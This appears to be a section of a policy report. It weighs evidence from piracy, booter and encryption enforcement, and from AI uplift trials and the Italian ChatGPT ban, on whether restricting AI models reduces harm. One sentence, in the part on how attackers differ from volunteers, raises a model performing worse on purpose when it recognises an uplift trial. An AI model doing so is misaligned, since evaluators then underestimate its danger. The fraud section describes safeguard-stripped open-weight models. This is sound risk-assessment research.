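When Adermon and Liang wrote their first version, in October 2010, no provider had yet handed over anyone's details under the law. Five audiobook publishers had asked for a name on the law's first day, but that case and the later ones were all stuck in appeals. The early fall in piracy was therefore mostly a response to expected enforcement that didn't come. The economists suggest, in a passage quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014), that deterrence faded because legal cases were few and slow, and that lasting success seems to require convictions. This is plausible, but Sweden had no stricter version of the law for comparison, so the data can't show that convictions would have kept piracy down.

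Some Swedes may also have been frightened by the heavily publicised prosecution of the operators of The Pirate Bay, the largest BitTorrent site. The operators went on trial that February, and the court found them guilty on 17 April.

The recovery is uncertain too, because lawful streaming also produces traffic. In a 2010 survey, 216 people said they were downloading less music from file-sharing sites than a year earlier. Of these, 56% gave Spotify, a lawful streaming service, as a reason, and 34% gave the law. If streaming replaced some of the lost traffic, piracy recovered less than the table suggests. Streaming could also explain why the effect on physical sales faded, since people who stream music have less reason to buy discs.

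### France, where sales rose before the law existed

France's HADOPI law gave people caught sharing files two warnings. After a third offence within a year, a judge could impose penalties such as suspending the person's internet account for up to a month.

Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared weekly sales on iTunes, Apple's music shop, in France and five other European countries. French sales began to rise relative to sales in the other countries in March 2009, when parliament was debating the anti-piracy law and Google searches for its name jumped. The law took effect in October 2009. The agency enforcing it sent its first warnings in September 2010 and had penalised nobody by May 2011, when the data end. From the end of March 2009, French sales were on average 22–25% higher than the comparison predicted. Songs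 from the four largest record companies sold about 491,000 copies a week instead of the predicted 401,000.

The estimated increase was 30% for rap and hip hop, which French people pirated most, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for a group of rarely pirated genres such as classical music and jazz. Pirates switching to buying music would produce this pattern, while a general promotion of iTunes probably would not. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an equal increase in every genre.

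The French effect seems to have lasted much longer than the Swedish one, but the French study measured only digital sales. In Sweden, digital sales also stayed high after traffic had recovered. A pirate who opens an account with a lawful service during a scare may keep it after going back to pirating, so the French sales figures can't show whether piracy stayed down. The later months also include the agency's warnings and an education campaign, and therefore no longer isolate the effect of expecting enforcement.

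An evaluator could easily miss such an effect because of its timing. Someone who took October 2009 as the start of the policy would have counted about six months of raised sales in the "before" period, and might have concluded that the law did very little. The same mistake is possible with any restriction that a government or company announces in advance.

### Blocking one website or many

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block pirate websites. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The files stayed online, and users could still go to a different site or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

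The blocks applied to nearly everybody in Britain at once, so there was no unaffected group to use as a comparison. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users. Someone who had visited those sites 20 times a month lost more than someone who had visited once, so the heavy user's behaviour should change more if the block has any effect. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the blocks. It could also be used to study what happens when an AI provider withdraws a model from all its customers on the same day, as long as somebody can see what they use afterwards. Danaher and colleagues used data from a company whose tracking software recorded every site visit on volunteers' computers.

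| Block | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site, May 2012 | More visits to torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fewer visits to file-hosting sites, no fall for torrent sites | +8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fewer visits | +7% to +12% |

The percentages are for people who had used the blocked sites. All three blocks worked in the narrow sense that visits to the blocked sites fell by 80% or more, so a provider that judged its success by that drop would have rated them about equally.

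Danaher and colleagues think that blocking many sites works better because people then have to find a new site, learn to use it and decide whether to trust it. An invented example shows how quickly this problem can grow. Suppose there are 60 equally popular pirate sites and each user knows three of them. If a court blocks one site, every user still knows at least two that work. If it blocks 19, the chance that a user has lost all three is

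(19 × 18 × 17) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 3%.

If it blocks 53, the chance is 68%. Blocking nearly three times as many sites strands more than twenty times as many users.

Danaher and colleagues doubt that the blocks worked instead by making people afraid of punishment, because fear should also have reduced visits to torrent sites in 2013, and visits did not fall. Their inference is reasonable but weak, since heavy users had begun to visit other torrent sites more often before the block.

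Paid streaming became much more common in Britain between 2012 and 2014, so the number of blocked sites may not explain the whole difference. Netflix had opened there in January 2012, only four months before the first block, and people who lost their pirate sites in 2014 had a better-known lawful alternative. The study also followed users for only three months after each block, so it can't show whether they eventually found new pirate sites. The film companies' trade association helps fund the research programme behind the study, and the companies have an interest in the answer. Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the programme guarantees his right to publish whatever the results are.

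The 2014 data include 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month. After the block, their visits to pirate sites of all kinds fell from about 264 a month to 78. Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next. They still visited pirate sites more often after the block than the next-heaviest group had before it.

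### Closing a service

The police can shut down a hosted service, unlike a copied file, by arresting its operator or seizing its domain name and servers. The effect of a closure depends on what the service provided. In June 2011, the authorities shut down kino.to, which had 79% of the German market for pirated video streaming. The site held links to films stored on other companies' computers, so the films stayed online after it closed. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed the web browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain throughout that year.

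After the raid on kino.to, visits to pirate sites fell by about 27% among people who had used it, much less than the site's market share would suggest. Among all Germans, they fell by only 4.5%, and there was little sign of people moving to lawful services. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2015), an earlier version of the study, describes the fall as short-lived. Over the following six months, one existing rival and one new site each took about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. The next raid would therefore have had to hit several sites to reach as many users.

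The closure also brought publicity to piracy. People who had never used kino.to but clicked on news articles about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The effect came mainly from articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers need not fear prosecution. People choose which articles to read, so some of these readers may already have been looking for free films, but an article that listed other sites could plausibly have helped them find some.

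Megaupload was a different kind of target because it stored the files itself, more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. When the authorities closed it, links to those files on many other sites stopped working. Danaher and colleagues cite an estimate that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5–8.5% as a result. Aguiar and colleagues report that within days, two of Megaupload's competitors stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded. The closure had apparently frightened their operators, who had more to lose than their users did.

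### Attacks for hire

Piracy studies mostly measure sales, while research on "booters" comes closer to measuring harm. Booters are websites that charge a small fee to flood a target with traffic and force it offline, so their customers need almost no technical skill. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a British research group, records these attacks with decoy servers that attackers try to exploit, which gives researchers a count that does not come from police.

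Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used interrupted time series to look for changes in this count after police operations. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader action had longer-lasting effects. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised. In December 2018, an FBI operation that combined arrests with the seizure of several sites reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

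Search advertising, a cheaper measure, may also have worked. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing while the campaign ran, but attacks on American targets kept increasing. The law had not changed, so any effect came from changing what people believed about it.

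Police in several countries seized many more booters in December 2022 and again in 2023. Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back under new names, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals. Total attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave, but for no more than about six weeks. The second wave had very little effect.

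These operations are easier to compare if we multiply the size of each reduction by its duration. Cutting attacks by a third for ten weeks prevents about 3.3 weeks' worth of attacks at the normal rate. Cutting them by 20–40% for six weeks prevents 1.2 to 2.4 weeks' worth. The larger campaign probably achieved less by this measure, though both figures are rough and depend on what attackers would otherwise have done.

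### American controls on exporting encryption

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. From 1954, the United States put encryption in the same legal category as tanks and missiles, and exporting it without permission was a federal crime. The government had a practical advantage for much of this period because few people outside it had advanced encryption. That changed in the late 1970s, when academics published methods that any capable programmer could use, but the controls remained for another two decades.

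By the early 1990s, American companies were selling versions of their software with weaker encryption abroad. These often used keys of 40 bits (ones and zeros), which allow 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. The stronger versions sold at home commonly used 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker would have to search 2⁸⁸ times as many.

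The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary commercial products, but they did little to stop determined foreigners from getting it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, put a free encryption program called PGP on the internet, and activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. People who used whatever encryption came with their software got the weak version. The delay in months is hard to estimate without a good comparison group, since the rest of the world faced the same American rules and the internet was spreading at the same time.

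The government relaxed the controls for several reasons. Banks and online shops needed encryption, and software companies were losing their advantage over foreign competitors. The government had proposed a compromise called the Clipper Chip, which offered strong encryption that police could unlock with a court order, but dropped it in 1996 after fierce opposition. That year a federal court also ruled that the US Constitution protects source code as speech. In 2000, the government removed most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption.

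An AI model is much harder to recreate from a published description than an encryption program, because someone still has to pay to train it. The legal precedent may not carry over to AI either, because it concerned code that a person had written, and courts could treat the numbers that training produces differently.

### What makes an effect last, and how AI compares

Enforcement generally had the shortest effect where people already knew of a good substitute. When kino.to closed, German viewers had other sites with the same films, while Megaupload's closure removed many of the files themselves. A restriction on the best AI model starts in a stronger position than either closure, because at first only a few companies may have anything comparable. It becomes more like the kino.to case once an open-weight model catches up and several websites offer the same weights.

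The effect of enforcement also depends on how much skill users need to switch to an alternative. Changing to another film site takes minutes, but many booter customers can't launch an attack without a booter. Closing one stops them until they find another, but doesn't affect attackers who can write their own tools. Similarly, restricting a hosted AI model should most affect people who can't set up an open-weight model themselves. The effect on them may be brief, since another company can set one up and sell access to it.

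People in Sweden and France changed their behaviour as news about enforcement came out, long before any penalties. An AI company can usually do no more than close an account, so it can probably frighten people less than a government can.

Most piracy studies measure sales, the outcome that is hardest to apply to AI. Enforcement raises music sales when people who stop pirating songs buy them from lawful shops, but a criminal who loses access to a hacking model has no lawful product to buy instead. The fall in piracy is therefore more relevant to AI, and in these studies it was often smaller, shorter-lived or less certain than the rise in sales.

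Interruptions are also less effective against someone who needs a capability only once. Losing access for six weeks reduces the number of pirated films a person watches, but someone planning a single attack can often wait until access returns.

Finally, record companies lose roughly similar amounts to each of many ordinary pirates, whereas a few users may cause most of the harm from an AI model. Suppose 950 casual users each have a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident, and 50 determined users each have a 10% chance. The expected number of incidents is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95. A restriction that stops half of the casual users and none of the determined ones reduces the number of users by 47.5% but expected incidents by only 8%. Most of the piracy research in effect counts users, and a study that did the same here would make the restriction look about six times as effective as it was.

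## What access to an AI capability adds to a person's power to do harm

A restriction on an AI model can prevent no more harm than access to the model would have added. Access can lead more people to attempt something harmful, and those who try may succeed more often. In the earlier example, a model raised the success rate of 1,000 would-be intruders from 2% to 5%, which added 30 break-ins a year. If the model also led another 200 people to try, they would add 10 more at the same 5% rate, and a perfect restriction could prevent 40 break-ins a year.

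Research on uplift almost always leaves out the extra ten, because researchers recruit volunteers and ask all of them to attempt the task.

### Choosing the comparison

Uplift is the difference between a person's success with a model and their success with an alternative, so it depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Here are more invented numbers for one person and one task.

| Tools available | Chance of success | Uplift from the restricted model |
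|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15 percentage points |
| Internet search | 12% | 8 percentage points |
| Best model that remains available | 18% | 2 percentage points |
| Restricted model | 20% | |

The 2-point figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to restrict this one model, because someone who loses access will turn to the next best alternative. The 8-point figure would matter to a government that could somehow remove all AI models. The 15-point figure mostly measures the value of being able to look things up.

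Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that it usually means a change in what people can do, but avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase doesn't specify the design, the quantity or the direction of the effect. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses the word for changes in a model's test scores under different access conditions. Those changes don't measure what a person can do.

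Most trials compare a model with internet search. This comparison can overstate the effect of restricting a single model, because people could still get help from other models.

Comparing each new model with the best existing one can hide a gradual increase in risk. If five developers in turn publish models that each add 2 points, every release looks nearly harmless, but together they add 10. A government deciding whether to restrict the whole series would need to compare the last model with what people had before the first.

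### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work in a real laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

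The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers blocked AI tools for this group, including AI summaries in search results, and stopped both groups from asking other people for help. Four people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

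The main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| A "typical" task, estimated later | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but only by one person, which means very little. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, though that difference could also be due to chance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. That difference is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because excluding people who missed sessions can make the groups less alike, and Hong and colleagues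 did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

Because so few people finished the whole sequence, the researchers afterwards combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. Both intervals in the table end at 2.62 by coincidence, since one is for the three tasks together and the other is for a single typical task.

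The AI group also got further on tasks that people didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress, even though it didn't clearly help them finish.

### What the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues had planned for a rise in the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The trial rules out effects this large for these volunteers and models. A standard calculation from the counts in the table puts the difference between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 7 points in favour of the AI group.

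An increase of seven percentage points would roughly double the internet group's success rate of 6.6%. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is close to a doubling of the success rate when rates are this low. "No significant difference" therefore means that AI didn't transform what these beginners could do, but it may have made them considerably more successful.

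The figure of 1.42 is easy to misuse because it applies to one task, while an attack requires many. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would make completing all three 2.9 times as likely. That is slightly above the range the trial found for the core sequence, so gains probably didn't compound that strongly here, though they might in a longer project.

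The trial also left out several steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one working project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

In a post for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's authors says the result was informative partly because it surprised most experts, some of whom lowered their estimates of the risk. The trial also gives later trials a baseline for how well novices do without AI. But it addresses only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, and nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

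Trials could underestimate what AI models add to a person's power to do harm, because the results depend on both the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it. In one trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. When people assembled DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but that wouldn't necessarily help a beginner who needs to see how an experienced person handles cells.

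### Problems on a computer and plans on paper

AI helped much more with biology problems that people could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices, using models from about the same period as the laboratory trial. Participants got about 5% of the answers right with internet search alone, and just over 17% when they also had AI models.

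The study found an odds ratio of 4.16, meaning that AI multiplied novices' odds of success by 4.16. It reports this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to a chance of 18%. In the study, accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, a rise of about 12 percentage points. The rise in points is usually the most useful figure for estimating harm, because it can be multiplied directly by the number of people who would make an attempt.

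The AI group's advantage disappeared in a long virology exercise, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given every participant the paper describing the method. If they are right, much of the benefit of AI in this exercise would have come from finding the right source, and someone who already had it would gain little.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49%, novices with AI 25%, and experts without AI about 33%. A model's test score can therefore greatly overstate what it adds to a person's ability.

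An Amazon study of attack plans had similar results. In the study, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group could use an unreleased AI model, another could use only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

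The experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, but the study found "material uplift" only for radiological attacks. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. This standard is demanding, so smaller but real improvements in the other three fields could have missed it. Amazon then added safeguards, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer provided material uplift when they retested it.

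Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions of success. The laboratory trial gives some reason for caution about such predictions, because forecasters had expected AI to help novices much more than it did.

The gap between a model's ability and its user's success should be smaller for hacking than for biology, because a model can't grow cells for a novice but can write an attack program and run it. When AISI's tests show that a model can break into a simulated network by itself, they also show roughly what a user could achieve with the same model, instructions and tools. Even these tests don't directly measure success, since a real target may have defenders who notice the attack.

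### What a model's answers show about fraud

Grading a model's answers is cheaper than a trial because it requires no participants. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, used this approach at AISI to study romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation fraud. They ran 1,674 conversations of 12 requests each (20,088 tests) on 14 models. The requests covered six stages of a fraud, from planning it to reaching more victims.

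Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 6 for how ready it was to use in a fraud and, separately, for how useful its information was. The researchers had developed the grading criteria with law-enforcement experts. A score of 1 meant a refusal, and a 2 meant generic material or the equivalent of a basic web search. An answer that scored 4 for readiness could be used immediately.

| | Scored 1 or 2, all models | Scored 4 or more, all models | Scored 4 or more, two models without safeguards |
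|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness for use | 88.5% | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Usefulness of information | 67.5% | 7.5% | 10.7% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that current models provide fairly little uplift for fraud unless users make a serious effort to get round the safeguards. That reasonably summarizes the average answer, but a fraudster can choose a more helpful model than the average. The two models in the last column, open-weight models altered to remove their safeguards, gave immediately usable material about four times as often as the models did overall. Restricting a well-guarded hosted model may therefore have little effect on fraud, because people can get more help elsewhere.

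The study also relied on experts' judgment of what a search would have found, without running any actual searches for comparison. Nearly a third of the answers scored above the level of a basic search for information, but we don't know whether a fraudster with an hour and a search engine would have done as well.

The percentages have narrow intervals, such as 0.2 points either side of 88.5%, because the tests collected a large number of answers. But those answers all responded to the same 216 requests about three kinds of fraud, and the results could be quite different for other kinds. The tests also covered only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images or video.

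Even if every answer a model gave a scammer earned a perfect grade, researchers still wouldn't know whether victims would pay. An experienced romance scammer already has letters that work, so a good draft may add nothing. But the same scammer might use a model to talk to fifty victims instead of five, which would greatly increase the harm even if no message were better than before. To measure that increase, researchers would need to know how many victims a scammer can handle with and without the model, and how much money those victims lose.

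### Looking for the effect in crime records

Crime records cover real criminals and can show increases in both attempts and successes. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) used an interrupted time series to look for a change in weekly reports to two abuse-reporting websites after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AbuseIPDB supplied 464 million reports of internet addresses involved in malicious activity, from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse supplied 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams, from January 2021 to October 2023.

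Their equation for the number of reports in week *t* is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × Timeₜ + β₂ × Interventionₜ + β₃ × Time after interventionₜ + εₜ.

Time counts the weeks since the data began. Intervention is 0 before the release of ChatGPT and 1 afterwards, and the third variable counts the weeks since the release. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the weekly trend before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend after it. εₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

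| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Earlier weekly trend (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

Both jumps are statistically significant. On these figures, the jump is about 24% for AbuseIPDB reports, from about 4.6 million a week just before the release, and about 76% for scams, from roughly 950 a week.

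The later trends are less certain. Luu and Samuel call the decline of 16,670 a week trivial next to a jump of 1.12 million, but over 47 weeks it would have cancelled about 70% of the jump. The decline could also be due to chance. The extra growth in scams was barely statistically significant in the first analysis, and was not significant in a second that allowed for the price of Bitcoin and for each week's tendency to resemble the last. The jump in scams remained significant.

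The published scam coefficients also don't reproduce the total number of reports in the data, although a regression like this one should. They add up to only about 163,000 over the whole period, instead of 281,115, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The same check on the malicious addresses gives approximately the right total.

A larger problem is that the study has no unaffected group for comparison, so anything else that changed around the end of November 2022 could have caused the jumps. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, and if a few large ones did so that month, reports would rise even if attacks did not. News about ChatGPT could have made people more alert to scams and more likely to report them. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt earlier in November, and scammers may have targeted its anxious customers.

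The suddenness of the jumps also makes ChatGPT a less likely cause. Criminals would need time to hear about it, learn to use it and build it into their work, so any rise should have been gradual. Instead, reports of malicious addresses jumped at once and then stopped growing. Much malicious traffic comes from programs that scan the internet automatically, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could have increased that traffic by a quarter within days.

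Luu and Samuel advise caution about cause and effect, and mention that a control series would help to rule out other explanations. One could compare scams that rely on persuasive writing with kinds of abuse that don't. If only the first kind rose, changes in reporting would be a less likely explanation. One could also repeat the analysis as if the release had happened on other dates, such as in June 2022. If similar jumps appeared on those dates, the November jump would no longer be unusual.

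Even a sound estimate would describe what happened when a new kind of tool became available to almost everybody. It wouldn't show how much harm a company could prevent today by withholding one model while others remain available.

### How attackers differ from volunteers

The participants in the laboratory trial had some advantages over attackers, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to hide what they were doing. But an attacker may be more determined and can keep going for longer than the trial's eight weeks. More time could shrink the effect of AI if people without it eventually learn the same things, or enlarge it if the people who got further with AI's help go on to finish. We can't tell from the trial which is more likely.

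AI may help experts in different ways than it helps novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that it may help experts with the parts of a project outside their own field. Suppose that a model raises the success rate of 1,000 novices from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that of 20 experts from 40% to 50%. It adds two successful attacks in each group. In a trial, the first effect would appear as a tripling of the success rate and the second as an increase of a quarter, although they are equally harmful. Trials with experts are also harder to run. According to METR's post, teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

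*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that a model will perform worse than it could if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial. A low result could then understate how much the model would help an attacker.

Finally, trial results lag behind new models. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested a model released in 2026. Some evidence suggests that newer models can supply more knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The 2025 trial tested whether novices could follow such guidance, but only with earlier models.

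The main obstacle to running such trials more often is finding people who can organise them. This one cost $1.9 million, which is less than one well-known set of biology tests for AI models cost, but a team of four spent more than a year on it. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. This could work for hosted models, because a provider can tighten access if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

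## What happened when access to AI models was banned or withdrawn

Unlike a trial, in which volunteers do tasks that researchers set, a real restriction interrupts people's own work and gives them a reason to get round it. Researchers have studied Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, OpenAI's exclusion of China, Russia and other countries from the same service, and the American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. None of these was imposed at random, but each left some people unaffected who could serve as a comparison group.

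### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI switched the service off for users in Italy. The authority lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. ChatGPT was four months old and far weaker than current models, so we can't infer the effects of a similar ban today from this episode. It is still a good example of how hard it is to measure a ban's effect.

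The main studies use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of each public change. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. It reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

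That figure covers only the chance that a user published a release, meaning a version of a program that is ready for other people to install. Among users who named an employer or other organisation on their profile, this chance was about 2.4% a day, and the ban reduced it by 1.2 percentage points. Based on the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about a tenth to a fall of about nine-tenths. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change for these users, and users who named no organisation showed none on any of the four measures, so only one of the eight results was significant. Even if the ban had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

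*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the first paper, covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison group. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four working days after the ban with four working days in the week before. They found no significant overall change in whether people did any productive work on a given day, but users closed fewer "issues" (bug reports or requests for improvements). People with newer accounts became slightly more active, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong, though they also mention that it may have distracted them.

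In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ban. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, and matched the Italians with users elsewhere who had similar profiles and past activity. They measured productivity by the number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes per week.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
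|---|---|---|
| Part of the ban studied | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Outcome | Any productive work that day | Amount of code work that week |
| All users | No significant change | −6.4% |
| Newer users | About +8% (accounts opened since 2017) | −15.2% (newest quarter of accounts) |
| More experienced users | No significant change | No significant change |

The 8% rise is only borderline significant, although a similar measure of output passed a stricter test.

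Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and feedback. This can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week of the ban, the largest of the four weeks. The choice of outcome may matter more, since a programmer who makes five changes a day instead of ten still counts as active even though their output has halved.

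Both studies also share a weakness that their margins of error don't reflect. They count each developer as a separate piece of evidence, but there was only one ban, in one country. Anything else that changed in Italy that April, such as the Easter holiday on 9 April, would have affected thousands of Italian developers together. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis for the week before Easter 2022 and found no similar pattern, and Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days. Nobody can check for every possible event, though.

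A result in *Beyond Code* suggests that this problem is real. After the ban ended, Italians took part in code reviews and discussions 9.6% more than before it began, relative to the comparison group. Bonabi and colleagues present this as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, but Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so access alone can't explain the difference. They may have been catching up on postponed work, or something else may have changed in Italy. If unrelated changes can be as large as 9.6%, a fall of 6.4% during the ban is not very strong evidence that the ban caused it.

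### How many Italians lost ChatGPT?

Italians quickly looked for ways round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared internet use in Italy with a prediction based on other European Union countries. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than predicted, and over the working week they averaged 21 points higher. These points are on Google's 0-to-100 scale, which measures interest in a topic relative to all searches in the country, so they don't show how many Italians looked for a VPN or the percentage by which searches rose.

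They also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians connecting to it in the ordinary way hardly changed, but the number using "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to identify, rose by about 9%. These figures cover the whole country, so we can't use them to work out how many programmers kept using ChatGPT.

The GitHub studies therefore count as "banned" many people who got round the ban, as well as people who had never used ChatGPT. They estimate an intention-to-treat effect, in this case that of being in Italy during the ban. To get from there to the effect of losing ChatGPT, we need to know how many people lost it. Suppose that 30% of Italian developers used ChatGPT, and that half of them got round the ban. Then 15% lost access. If the ban affected nobody else, an average fall of 6.4% means that those who lost ChatGPT produced

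6.4% / 0.15 ≈ 43%

less than before. If only 5% got round the ban and 25% lost access, the same calculation gives 26%.

The condition that the ban affected only people who lost ChatGPT is also doubtful. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that output fell because people were spending time getting round the ban, which would have reduced the output of people who kept ChatGPT. If the 15% who got round the ban each lost a tenth of their output this way, they would account for 1.5 of the 6.4 points, and the loss among people without ChatGPT would be about 33% instead of 43%.

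In the later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky call their results a lower bound because evasion dilutes the effect. This holds only if the ban affected people solely through the loss of ChatGPT. To avoid the dilution, Bonabi and colleagues looked only at the first week, when they expected few people to be using VPNs, and found similar effects. But interest in VPNs was highest on the first working day, so some people were probably evading the ban that week too.

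Developers could also have switched to another AI tool. Bonabi and colleagues report that the rival chatbots from Google and Anthropic had not yet launched in Europe, but GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, was still available. If many developers had switched to Copilot, output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and by 8.5% in others. Bonabi and colleagues consider these results similar and conclude that few developers switched. The difference could easily be due to chance, but switching would also produce a smaller drop in the supported languages, so the results don't rule out switching.

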